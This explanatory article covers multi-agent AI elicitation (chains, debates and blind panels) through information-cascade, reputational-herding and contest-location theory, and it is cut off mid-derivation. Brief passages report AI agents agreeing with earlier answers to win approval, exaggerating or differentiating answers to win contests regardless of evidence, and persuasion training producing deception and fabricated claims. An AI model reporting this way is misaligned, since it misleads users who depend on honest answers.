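# When AI agents answer in sequence: copying earlier answers or taking distinct positions

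## Ways of asking several AI agents the same question

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works on a task under a set of instructions. Developers often ask several agents the same question, hoping that the group will be right more often than a single agent. The agents may be copies of one model or models from different companies. In blind elicitation, the asker collects every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. In sequential elicitation, the asker questions the agents one at a time, and later agents see the earlier answers. An agent that has read an earlier answer may repeat it, take a different position or use it to correct a mistake, and someone who sees only the finished answers cannot easily tell which happened.

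### Four arrangements

For example, a tenant might paste a lease into a program and ask whether it allows them to leave after six months. A break clause near the end does allow this. The program passes the question to agents A, B and C. If each agent read the lease independently, A would stop at the heading "Minimum term: twelve months" and say no, while B and C would find the break clause and say yes.

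When the agents answer blind and their answers are counted as votes, yes wins two to one, whatever order the program calls them in. Developers call such a group an ensemble. When the voters are repeated runs of a single model, the technique is called self-consistency, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes it as the standard approach in competition mathematics. Panels of model judges, in which several models grade a text or pick the better of two answers, often vote blind as well.

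In a chain, A answers first and says no. B then sees both the lease and A's answer. If B agrees with A, C sees two no answers, and the tenant may get a unanimous wrong answer even though most of the agents would have been right on their own. If B answers first, the same three agents may well end on yes. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of multi-agent systems, says that chains produce coherence because each agent takes in everything before it, but warns that early inaccuracies carry into every later step. Agents can also be shown only a count of the earlier answers. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran chains of 720 agents this way in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent could see the running count of earlier recommendations as it picked four of 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. A separate group of 1,440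 agents saw no counts and served as the baseline.

Chains and blind answers both appear in ordinary office software. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes how, in Microsoft's Researcher agent, one model can write a draft for a second model to review and improve. Alternatively, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model explains where the reports agree and differ.

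In synchronous debate, all agents answer at once without seeing each other's answers, then read them and answer again. In the lease example, the agents answer no, yes and yes in the first round. In the second, A reads two arguments for yes and may change its answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran such debates between pairs of models on 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. The models had to say who was at fault, and a debate ended when they agreed or after four rounds.

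Forecasting panels use a shorter version. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three models first made separate forecasts. Each then read all three forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and revised its own. The median became the group's forecast. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) adapts the Delphi method, a procedure for human experts, to risk estimates. A mediator gives the panel summary statistics and the main arguments, without names, and the panel estimates again.

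In round-robin debate, the agents speak in turn within each round. The first round is a chain, so B reads A's no before answering. Unlike in a plain chain, A then gets another turn after seeing B's and C's answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran the same disputes through this format in every speaking order. *ChatEval* (2023), an early panel of model judges, got better results when agents spoke one by one than when they spoke at once, though only with three ChatGPT agents over two turns. In a related format, debate before a judge, two agents argue against each other, and a person or model reads the arguments and decides.

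Designers can also mix the forms. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), agents that normally respond in turn each wrote a first draft before reading anyone else's, and task performance rose by up to 3.3%. The study used Llama 3 models, which are now old, but its result fits a comparison in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), where three small models discussed 20 economic events. Agents that never saw each other's messages had less vocabulary in common than agents in any debate format, although overlap in words is a crude measure of overlap in ideas.

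### What one answer is worth

An agent's private signal is the evidence or judgment it has before it sees any other agent's answer. In the example, this is its own reading of the lease. The public belief is the probability that an observer assigns to a claim from the visible answers alone. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) tracks the log-odds of the public belief, the logarithm of the odds for the claim, through a sequence of agents.

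Suppose each agent is right two times in three, whichever answer is true, and the tenant starts at even odds. An agent says yes with probability 2/3 if yes is correct and 1/3 if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two numbers:

1/1 × (2/3) / (1/3) = 2/1

One yes therefore moves even odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A second, independent yes moves them to 4 to 1, or 80%. A no halves the odds. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so in base 2 each independent yes adds one to the log-odds and each no subtracts one.

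The sum is valid only while each answer adds its own signal. Suppose B sees A say yes before answering. In the simple model that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, B gives A's answer the same weight as its own reading. If B also reads the lease as a yes, it says yes. If it reads the lease as a no, the two signals cancel and B tosses a coin. B then says yes with probability 5/6 when yes is correct (2/3 plus half of 1/3) and 2/3 when it is not (1/3 plus half of 2/3). The ratio is 5/4, so B's yes lifts the odds from 2 to 1 to only 2.5 to 1, whereas a yes given without seeing A's answer would have lifted them to 4 to 1. If B just repeated A's answer, the odds would stay at 2 to 1.

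The result also depends on whether agents pass on their evidence or only their answers. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when agents see their predecessors' signals, evidence keeps accumulating and the public belief approaches the truth. When agents see only their predecessors' choices, an information cascade can stop this accumulation after a few agents. An agent that quotes the break clause instead of just answering yes gives the next agent something to check.

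### Independent and shared errors

If three blind agents are each right two-thirds of the time and err independently, their majority is correct 74% of the time. With nine agents, this rises to 86%, because the majority is wrong only if at least five err on the same question, and independent errors seldom coincide that often. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the majority's chance of being correct approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, provided that they are independent and each is better than chance.

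Now suppose the heading about twelve months causes every agent's error. The agents then make their errors together, and if those errors coincide completely, a panel of nine is right two times in three, no more often than one agent.

Real panels fall between these cases, and can be closer to the second. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Single judges were right about 68% of the time. A simulation of the same judges voting independently predicted about 94% for the panel. The real panel reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

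Under a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ = 0.391, nine judges count as 2.18 independent votes. More judges of the same sort would not help much, since that number can never exceed 1/ρ, here about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

The correct label in that test was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and the items were chosen to include many that divide people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. This explanation is weaker for an exam with an answer key. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right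 answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Using models from several companies only partly prevents agents from making the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

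Copies of one model share errors even when they respond without seeing each other's answers, because they all draw from the same probabilities. Randomness varies the wording of each run and sometimes the verdict, but it doesn't change whatever in the model's training makes the heading misleading. If 60% of a model's runs on the lease question end in "no", the wrong answer, then one run is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine runs 27%, and a majority vote of 101 runs about 2%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this on hard science questions, where taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

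Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from one model to the same problem match. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four-option science questions, they matched 65% of the time, and 77% when the model reasoned at length first. Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, which roughly offset the harm that more matching errors did to voting.

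Small variations between copies of a model do little to make their answers more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two model judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. *Model Capability Dominates* tested giving each run its own problem-solving strategy, but this did not work.

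Blind elicitation stops agents from influencing each other's answers, but it does not remove the causes of error they share. Because these shared causes can lead agents to the same answer independently, agreement in a chain does not show that any agent copied. Only a blind baseline, such as the one in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, can distinguish copying from agreement that would have occurred anyway.

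### What the reward pays for

A language model's reward is usually a score given during training. An instruction to win, or a user who keeps only the best answer, can have a similar effect.

An agent rewarded for accuracy does best by reporting what it believes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the quadratic score 1 − (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An agent that believes the event has an 80% chance expects a score of 0.84 if it reports 80%, and about 0.82 if it exaggerates to 95%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used five rules with this property to train AI forecasters. An agent rewarded this way has reason to treat earlier answers as evidence and weigh them by their reliability.

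Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that human forecasters who want to seem well informed may shade their forecasts towards the consensus to avoid bad publicity when they are wrong. Rewarding a language model during training for convincing a reader creates a similar incentive to look competent. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training on persuasive effect alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, and it traces fabricated claims partly to deception.

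Agents that compete for the best score have an incentive to move their reports apart. Witkowski and colleagues imagine two forecasters who put an event at 80% and 90% and compete for one prize, awarded for the better score. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting more than 90%, the first forecaster would instead win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. Agents that answer blind have to guess the rival's number to do this, but a later agent in a chain can read it.

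### Three views of the later agent

One theory predicts that later agents copy earlier answers, either because those answers outweigh their own evidence or because disagreeing would hurt their reputation. Another predicts that they take distinct positions, because a distinct answer earns more when only the best or most persuasive answer is rewarded. A third view is that later agents treat earlier answers as evidence, learn from them, and give better answers as a result.

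The reward distinguishes taking distinct positions from copying and learning, because agents gain from differing from earlier answers when they are in a contest. It is less useful for telling copying from learning, because an agent that cares only about accuracy may do either, depending on how much the earlier answers reveal.

The views also differ on how much evidence agreement gives the tenant. If A says no and then B and C say no, their three answers are little more evidence than one under the copying view. They are stronger evidence under the learning view, because B and C could check A's reasoning. If B and C stood to gain by giving a different answer but agreed anyway, their agreement is stronger evidence still.

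They also differ in what happens to A's misreading. If later agents copy A, they repeat the mistake. In a contest, some later agent will probably say yes, but it might have opposed A just as readily if A had been right. If later agents learn, B finds the break clause, and C reads B's answer, checks the lease and finds the clause too.

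## The view that later agents copy: information cascades and reputation

An agent that only wants the right answer can still have good reason to copy. Suppose agents A, B, C and D are asked in turn whether a lease allows the tenant to leave after six months, and A and B both say no. Even if C reads the lease the other way, it should say no, because two readers disagree with its single reading. D then sees three no answers and has much the same reason to copy them.

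*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses this reasoning to explain why groups of people settle on one behaviour so quickly and sometimes abandon it just as quickly. In one example, a referee for an academic journal learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. Since no referee judges perfectly, the earlier rejection is evidence, and the referee should lean towards rejecting the paper too. After two rejections, a third referee should lean further towards rejection. The theory doesn't assume that people enjoy conforming or fear punishment for standing out, so it could apply to software as well as to people.

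### How a lead of two answers starts a cascade

Suppose again that each agent's reading of the lease is right with probability 2/3, that the agents err independently, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Each agent sees every earlier answer and gives the answer it thinks more likely. If the evidence is balanced, it follows its own reading. A yes reading adds one to the base 2 log-odds of yes, and a no reading subtracts one.

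A has only its own reading of the lease, so its answer reveals that reading. Suppose A answers no, which puts the public log-odds at −1. If B also reads the lease as a no, its total is −2 and it says no. If B reads it as a yes, its total is 0, so it follows its own reading and says yes. Either way, B's answer reveals what B read. If B says yes, the public log-odds return to 0, and C has only its own reading to guide it, as A did.

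After a no from B, they stand at −2, which means odds of 4 to 1 against yes. C's reading can shift this by only one step, to −1 if it reads yes or −3 if it reads no, so C says no either way and its answer adds no information. D can work this out, so it faces the same −2 as C did and also says no, as does every agent after it. The public belief stays at 80% for no, however many agents answer.

To find how often such a cascade is wrong, take the answers in pairs and suppose yes is correct. Two agents starting from a balance both read the lease correctly with probability 4/9 and both misread it with probability 1/9. With the remaining probability of 4/9 they disagree, the log-odds return to 0, and the next two agents start again. The chance that the chain eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

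(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/(1 + 4) = 20%

The same figure follows from the public belief, which is 80% when the agents stop adding information and a cascade starts. A correctly calculated belief of 80% is wrong one time in five. A cascade takes 3.6 answers to start on average, and 96% of the time it has started after eight answers.

The majority answer in a chain of nine agents is right 79.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% when nine agents vote without seeing each other's answers. The chain's accuracy is slightly below 80% because a few chains are still undecided when the last agent answers.

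| Number of agents | Blind majority correct | Majority in a chain correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 77.4% |
| 9 | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

With three agents, the two arrangements are equally accurate, because the third reading affects the majority only when the first two disagree, and in that case C follows its own reading. Blind voting becomes more accurate with the fifth agent, and its advantage grows from there because blind votes keep adding evidence.

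Cascades are wrong more often when the individual agents are less accurate. If each agent is right 90% of the time, a lead of two gives odds of 81 to 1 that the leading answer is correct, and only about 1% of cascades are wrong. At 55% accuracy, about 40% of cascades are wrong.

The rule for ties matters too. In the original model, an agent tosses a coin when its evidence is evenly balanced. If readings are right two-thirds of the time, two yes answers then favor yes by only 2.5 to 1, but that is still enough for the third agent to ignore its own reading. At the same accuracy, a formula from Bikhchandani and colleagues puts the share of wrong cascades at 2/7, or about 29%. They also proved that cascades can start with more than two possible signals. If signals come from a finite list and each could occur whatever the truth is, then under mild further conditions a cascade eventually starts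 with probability one. Without a cascade, the evidence in the earlier answers would keep growing until it outweighed any single signal, and a cascade would then start.

All these figures assume independent errors, which overstates the benefit of a blind panel. When agents share many of their errors, as Kohli's nine judges did, adding agents improves a blind vote only slightly, so a chain loses little accuracy compared with a blind panel.

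A long cascade is easier to overturn than it looks. Suppose a trustworthy source published one more reading of the lease, as reliable as a single agent's, that contradicted a run of three hundred answers. The odds in favor of the run's answer would fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next agent's own reading could again affect its answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such public signals help when signals are right 75% of the time and agents toss coins in a tie. Without public signals, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. If about ten arrive during the thousand decisions, this rises to 98%.

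Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In his example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and general opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers that the first had information favouring A. This cancels out their own information, so they follow general opinion and also choose A, as do the other 98. The second person's choice is reasonable given what they know, but it hides information that would have sent everyone else to the better restaurant.

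In Banerjee's formal model, there are many options, only one is right, and some people have no information. If half the people have a signal and half of those signals are correct, the chance that nobody ever picks the right option is one in three, no matter how large the crowd is. Someone in a large crowd would almost certainly pick it if everyone chose without seeing the others' choices.

### Copying to look competent

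People who give advice for a living also want to be thought good at it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that this desire alone can make managers mimic each other's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with an informative signal, or dumb, with a signal that is pure noise, but doesn't know which type they are. The labour market then judges them by their decisions and by how the investment turns out.

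Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers' signals tend to coincide. Two managers who disagree are then more likely to be dumb, so the second has a reason to agree with the first regardless of their own signal. The assumption is plausible for language models, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers.

In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that copying doesn't need this assumption. Scharfstein and Stein had set the initial belief about the investment at a special value, which is 50% in the symmetric version of the model. At that value, if signals are independent, a second manager who disagrees with the first is indifferent between copying and reporting honestly, and so can report honestly. Even a slight change in the initial belief removes this indifference. In a long enough sequence, agents who care about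 their reputation end up copying with probability one, whatever the initial belief.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, worked out when an expert who cares about its reputation still gives useful information. An expert of precision r receives a signal that is right with probability r. The expert doesn't know its own ability, so r is an average over the possible levels. The truth is revealed after everyone has spoken, and the market then rates an expert higher if its statement was correct and lower if it was wrong. A correct yes improves the expert's reputation as much as a correct no, so the expert picks whichever statement is more likely to be correct.

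Let q be the public belief in yes just before the expert speaks. By Bayes' rule, an expert whose signal says no believes in yes with probability

(1 − r)q / [(1 − r)q + r(1 − q)]

An expert whose signal says no reports it honestly only if it then considers the probability of yes to be at most one half, which simplifies to q ≤ r. An expert whose signal says yes reports it honestly only if q ≥ 1 − r. The expert therefore reveals its signal only while the public belief q lies between 1 − r and r. Outside that range, an expert with the unpopular signal would report the popular one instead. Listeners know this, so they learn nothing from the expert's report.

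For r = 2/3 the limits are 1/3 and 2/3. Starting from even odds, one yes lifts the public belief to exactly 2/3, and the next expert still speaks honestly. A second yes lifts it to 80%, and from then on every expert of the same precision says yes. The cascade also starts at a lead of two, so in this simple model an expert who cares only about its reputation behaves like an agent who cares only about being right. A more precise expert stays credible for longer. With r = 0.9, it would still report a no signal when the public belief stood at 80%.

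The two motives can favor different answers when nobody checks which answer is right. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that if the evaluator can't observe the truth perfectly, experts start to care about how their statements compare with those of other experts. Many people who ask AI agents questions are in that evaluator's position. The tenant may never try to leave early, so may never learn which reading was right. If C's training rewards the tenant's approval, C has a reason to agree with A and B, since contradicting them can be enough to make it look mistaken.

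Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe a case in which asking experts in turn works better than asking them without letting them hear each other's answers. If experts know how able they are, the able ones always report honestly, while the less able sometimes hide an unpopular signal. A later expert who contradicts the first is then more likely to be able, so the listener can give the dissent extra weight. For this to work with language models, an agent would need a good idea of when its own reading is reliable.

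### How people behave in such chains

Anderson and Holt tested the cascade model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark, and another held one light and two dark. The experimenters threw a die to choose an urn, without showing the subjects which it was. Six subjects then took turns. Each saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn and announced a guess about which urn it was. The others heard the guess but didn't see the ball, which went back into the urn before the next draw. Subjects earned $2 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

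Each ball pointed to the right urn with probability 2/3, so the experiment matches the lease example. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. With these urns, anyone who simply counted the earlier guesses and their own ball would have made the same choices, so the result doesn't show that the subjects were applying Bayes' rule.

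In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded subjects for giving the same report as others. They observed substantial cascades in that version too. It is closer to the case where the tenant judges C by whether it agrees with A and B.

Later work found that people copy less than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that subjects usually followed their own signal even when they would have earned more by going against it. The average subject abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and notes that a larger dataset showed the same tendency, but weaker, and that a 2022 experiment found it only when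 subjects' own signal conflicted with what others had done.

This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps the group. In the lease example, if C reads yes after two no answers, the odds are exactly 2 to 1 against its reading. If every agent needed odds of more than 2 to 1 before going against its own reading, and all of them knew this, C would still say yes. A cascade would start only at a lead of three, which would take seven answers on average instead of 3.6. It would be wrong 1/(1 + 8) of the time, or 11% instead of 20%.

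People also make the opposite mistake of counting copies as independent opinions. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which four people at a time made a choice after seeing what earlier groups had chosen. Since every member of a group had seen the same history, later participants should have discounted the overlap, and sometimes should even have gone against the earlier choices. They rarely did, and on average they would have done better to ignore their predecessors. The same mistake would badly mislead the tenant. Nine independent yes answers give odds of 512 to 1, but nine from a chain of well-informed Bayesian agents give odds of only 4 to 1, because only the first two contain any information.

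Agranov and colleagues' own experiment had 606 subjects guess the colour of an urn over 20 rounds, with a new private draw in each round. Subjects who saw their group's earlier guesses did better than subjects who saw only their own draws, so imitation helped. But groups of eight did better than groups of four only when members could see each other's draws as well as their guesses. The four extra members therefore had useful information that the others didn't get from seeing their guesses alone.

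### What could break a cascade

The lease example allows only weak signals, which makes a cascade easy to start. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be, agents can settle on the wrong answer for good. They also showed that if there is no limit, some later agent will eventually have evidence strong enough to overturn any mistaken run, and the sequence converges on the truth. An agent that finds and understands the break clause has much stronger evidence than one whose reading is right two times in three.

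However, agents can take a long time to settle on the right answer. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues showed that learning from other agents' choices is slower than learning from their signals, and that for some kinds of signal the expected time until agents stop making mistakes is infinite. If the first two agents in a panel of nine give the same wrong answer, and each later agent has a one-in-ten chance of reading the lease carefully enough to contradict them, there is a 48% chance that none of the remaining seven does so.

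A yes or no also leaves out how confident an agent is. Suppose the agents report probabilities instead, and the reports from A and B show that both read the lease as a yes. C then reports 67% if it reads the lease as a no and 89% if it reads it as a yes. D can tell from the number which reading C had, so no cascade starts. Banerjee gives a similar example, in which each person estimates an unknown quantity and the estimates converge on the truth. He explains that herding happens only when choices are too coarse to reveal the information behind them.

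Chari and Kehoe answer this objection for financial markets, where investors can vary how much they invest, by showing that herds return once investors can also choose when to act. Their answer has little relevance to a chain of AI agents, because the program decides when each agent answers. A concern for reputation is a more serious obstacle. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that experts who want to look able send only two distinct messages in equilibrium, even when the truth, the signals and the experts' abilities can each take a continuous range of values. Asking for a percentage would then produce something like "high" or "low". D also has to trust that C's 67% is accurate and know which earlier answers C took into account.

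Language models usually give reasons with their answers, which may be the most important difference from the theory. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, nobody can prove what they know, but C can quote the break clause, and one accurate quotation can outweigh any number of "no" answers given without reasons.

Sharing reasons helps most when the next agent can check them. An agent answering a question about a lease can quote the sentence that settles it, but a forecast of next year's inflation rests on judgements that the next agent can't check in the same way. Reasons can also come from the cascade itself. If C says no because A and B did, it may then write a fluent argument for no, which D will treat as new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues chose to study visible actions partly because they thought actions might be more credible than words. Eating at a restaurant is better evidence that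 someone likes it than praising it is, but this doesn't carry over to AI agents, because an agent gives up nothing by choosing one answer over another.

Agents that work for the same user share a goal, so C might report its own reading to help D and E, even if it thinks that reading is probably wrong. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, studied agents who care about one another's choices, such as voters in a sequential election who all want the better candidate to win. They proved that herding is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects later agents to choose whatever looks best to them can do no better than to do the same. Some elections also have better equilibria, in which voters disregard earlier votes and do as well as if everyone had voted at once. A shared goal makes it possible to avoid a cascade, but the agents still have to settle on the better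 equilibrium. A developer could bring this about by instructing each AI agent to state its own reading before discussing anyone else's.

### A cascade theorem for language model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, proved that a sequence of agents built on language models forms an information cascade in finite time. In each agent, a language model reduces a text, such as a product review or a social media post, to a simple measurement. A separate program, which they call a Bayesian engine, combines that measurement with the public belief and chooses the best action. The next agent sees the action, updates the public belief and reads a text of its own. The theorem covers agents that share none, or a finite number, of their private measurements.

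This result depends mostly on the Bayesian engine, which guarantees that each agent weighs its predecessors' actions correctly and then acts on the total, as agents in the 1992 model do. The language model only supplies the engine with measurements. If these come from a short list, none of which would prove the answer, their strength is limited and the older theory would predict a cascade. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary chat model that reads a transcript of earlier answers, because such a model has no Bayesian engine. It may follow those answers more or less readily than it would under Bayes' rule, and it may respond to their tone or length.

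Jain and Krishnamurthy try to narrow the gap with a test that needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can be used on models they didn't build. It checks whether the model's choices fit those of an agent that maximises some utility minus a cost of attention. They applied it to a model classifying hate speech and estimated a utility function that fits its behaviour. This is weaker than showing that the model applies Bayes' rule to other agents' answers, because a model passes the test if any combination of utility function and attention cost fits its choices.

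They also simulated herding among agents that judged the quality of products or tried to identify users who spread hate speech. To delay herding, they had a controller decide how long agents should keep revealing their private measurements before acting only for themselves. Revealing a measurement helps later agents but gives up some of the agent's own privacy. Under certain conditions, the best policy is for the controller to make the switch when the public belief crosses a threshold.

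## The view that later agents differentiate: positioning and contests

The models of copying assume that an agent loses nothing when others give the same right answer. In a winner-take-all contest, where only the best answer earns a reward, agents that give the same right answer compete for a single reward. Suppose the tenant will reward one of the three agents, picking at random among those whose reading of the lease proves correct. If all three say no, each has at most one chance in three of the reward. If only one agent says yes, it gets the reward whenever yes is correct.

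Suppose A and B have both read the lease as a no and said so, and C answers last. If C thinks no is correct with probability p, saying no earns it p/3 on average and saying yes earns 1 − p. These are equal at p = 3/4, so C should say yes unless the odds against yes are worse than 3 to 1. Suppose each reading is right two times in three. If C reads the lease as a yes, the odds against yes are only 2 to 1, so it says yes, though an agent that cared only about being right would copy A and B. If C reads it as a no, the odds are 8 to 1 and it says no. C's answer therefore reveals its reading, and the cascade never starts. At this accuracy A and B also do best to report what they read, so a tenant who sees three no answers can put the odds in favor of no at 8 to 1, instead of 4 to 1 in a cascade.

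The same incentive can also destroy information. If readings were right only 55% of the time, three no readings would favour no by just 1.8 to 1, and C should say yes even though it read the lease as a no. This is strategic differentiation, in which C chooses a distinct answer because it wins more, whatever C's evidence. If readings were right more than 75% of the time, C would copy A and B even if it had read the lease as a yes and had to share the prize. In a longer chain, the evidence also comes to outweigh the advantage of a distinct answer, because each further independent no doubles the odds against yes but adds only one agent to share the prize with.

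### Two guesses on a line

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling studied two sellers who choose where to set up along a line of customers, each of whom buys from the nearer seller. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, point out that a forecaster's chance of being closest to the truth is determined in the same way as a seller's share of those customers.

Suppose agent A and then agent B guess a number between 0 and 100. Every value is equally likely, neither agent has private information, and the closer guess wins. If A says 60, B can guess just below 60 and win 60% of the time, because that guess is closer to every lower number. Guessing 40 would win only 50% of the time, since the two agents would split the range at 50, and guessing just above 60 would win only 40%. B can always take the longer side of the range and leave A the shorter one, so A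 does best to say 50, where the sides are equal. B then guesses right beside 50, and each wins half the time.

Two agents competing for one prize thus give almost the same answer, although neither has learned anything from the other or wants to conform. Someone who saw only the two numbers could easily mistake this for herding. Exact copying is also safe for the second agent. In *Min-Max Payoffs in a Two-Player Location Game*, which studies the sequential version, the follower can always secure at least half by choosing the leader's position. The agents also stay close if they take turns revising their guesses, because each jumps to the longer side of the other and both gradually move towards 50.

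### Room for a third agent

With three agents, 50 becomes a bad first guess. If A says 50, B can say slightly more than 50, and C's best guess is then slightly less than 50. B and C each win about half the time, and A, between them, almost never wins.

A can find a better guess by working backwards from C. Suppose A has said a and B has said a higher number b. C has three options:

- just below a, which wins about a% of the time
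- just above b, which wins about (100 − b)% of the time
- anywhere between them, which wins (b − a)/2 % of the time

The last figure doesn't depend on where in the gap C guesses, because C always takes half of it.

If A guesses 25, B's best reply is 75. All of C's options then win 25% of the time, and if C chooses 50, the middle of the gap, A and B each win 37.5% of the time. *Sequential Location among Firms with Foresight* (Prescott and Visscher, 1977) gives the same numbers for three firms that enter a market in turn, each correctly foreseeing what the later ones will do. If B guessed 70 instead, C would guess just above 70 and win 30% of the time, and B would win only 22.5%. A can't improve on 25 by moving inwards either. If A guessed 30, B could guess slightly more than 70, C would then do best just below 30, and A would win only 20% of the time.

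The first two agents leave a gap between their answers, and the third chooses an answer within it. The three answers end up evenly spread even though all three agents have the same information, so the spread does not reflect an honest difference of opinion.

This outcome depends on what C does when several guesses are equally good. Dewatripont (1987), in *The Role of Indifference in Sequential Models of Spatial Competition*, notes that Prescott and Visscher assumed C would choose the middle of the gap, and shows that other ways of choosing lead to very different results. In the best case for C, A says 10, B says 100 and C says 40, and they win 25%, 30% and 45% of the time. A and B accept this because each expects that if it guessed anything else, C would guess right beside it. The threat is credible because C would lose nothing by carrying it out, since every place in the gap gives it the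 same chance of winning.

C's share can therefore be anything from 25% to 45%, and the theory alone doesn't determine whether going last is good or bad. With language models, the answer would depend on how a model chooses among equally good options, and the earlier agents would have to know this in advance.

### Forecasting for a reputation or for a prize

Agents on Hotelling's line have no private evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen gave each forecaster some private evidence and compared what forecasters would report under different rewards. The forecasters all report at the same time, so the results apply directly to blind elicitation, where agents can't see each other's answers, and only by extension to a chain, where agents answer in sequence.

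Suppose the agents forecast next year's economic growth. Shared knowledge puts growth at μ, with precision ν, where precision means one divided by the variance. Each agent also has a private signal s, which equals true growth plus an independent error of precision τ. Everything follows a normal distribution. An agent that wants to be as accurate as possible averages the two figures, weighting each by its precision:

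honest forecast = w × s + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ/(τ + ν)

If shared knowledge points to 2% and the agent's signal to 4%, and the two are equally precise, then w is 0.50 and the honest forecast is 3%.

Now suppose the agent wants to appear well informed. At the end of the year, an evaluator infers the agent's signal from its forecast and thinks better of the agent if that signal is close to actual growth. An evaluator who assumes forecasts are honest will infer a signal of 4% from a forecast of 3%. But the agent expects growth of 3%, so it expects a signal of 4% to look about one point too high and would rather appear to have had a signal of 3%. An honest agent with that signal would forecast 2.5%, so this agent forecasts 2.5% too. It has applied the honest weight w twice, which gives its signal a weight of w², here 0.25.

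This shading works only if the evaluator takes forecasts at face value. Once the evaluator recognizes it, honest reporting still can't return, because renewed trust would give forecasters a reason to shade again. Reports can then shrink to "high" or "low", as in the reputation models of copying, so wanting a reputation for accuracy makes forecasters less accurate. If the shared estimate and the signal each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the two reports amount to forecasts of about 2.56% and 1.44%.

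In the contest, a very large number of agents forecast growth and those closest to the truth share a prize. What an agent can expect from forecasting some figure c depends on a fraction:

(how likely growth is to be c) / (how many rivals forecast c when growth is c)

The numerator is largest at the honest forecast of 3%. The curve is almost flat near its peak, so moving c slightly away from 3% barely lowers the numerator. The denominator keeps falling as c moves away from 2%, because every rival leans towards the shared figure and few of them will have forecast an unusual year. Moving c slightly above 3% therefore raises the fraction.

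If all the rivals were honest and the precisions equal, an agent would do best to ignore the shared figure and report its raw signal of 4%. The rivals have the same incentive, however, and as they spread out, unusual forecasts attract more company and the gain from exaggerating shrinks. The two forces balance when every agent gives its signal a weight C for which τ(1 − C) = νC². Solving for C gives

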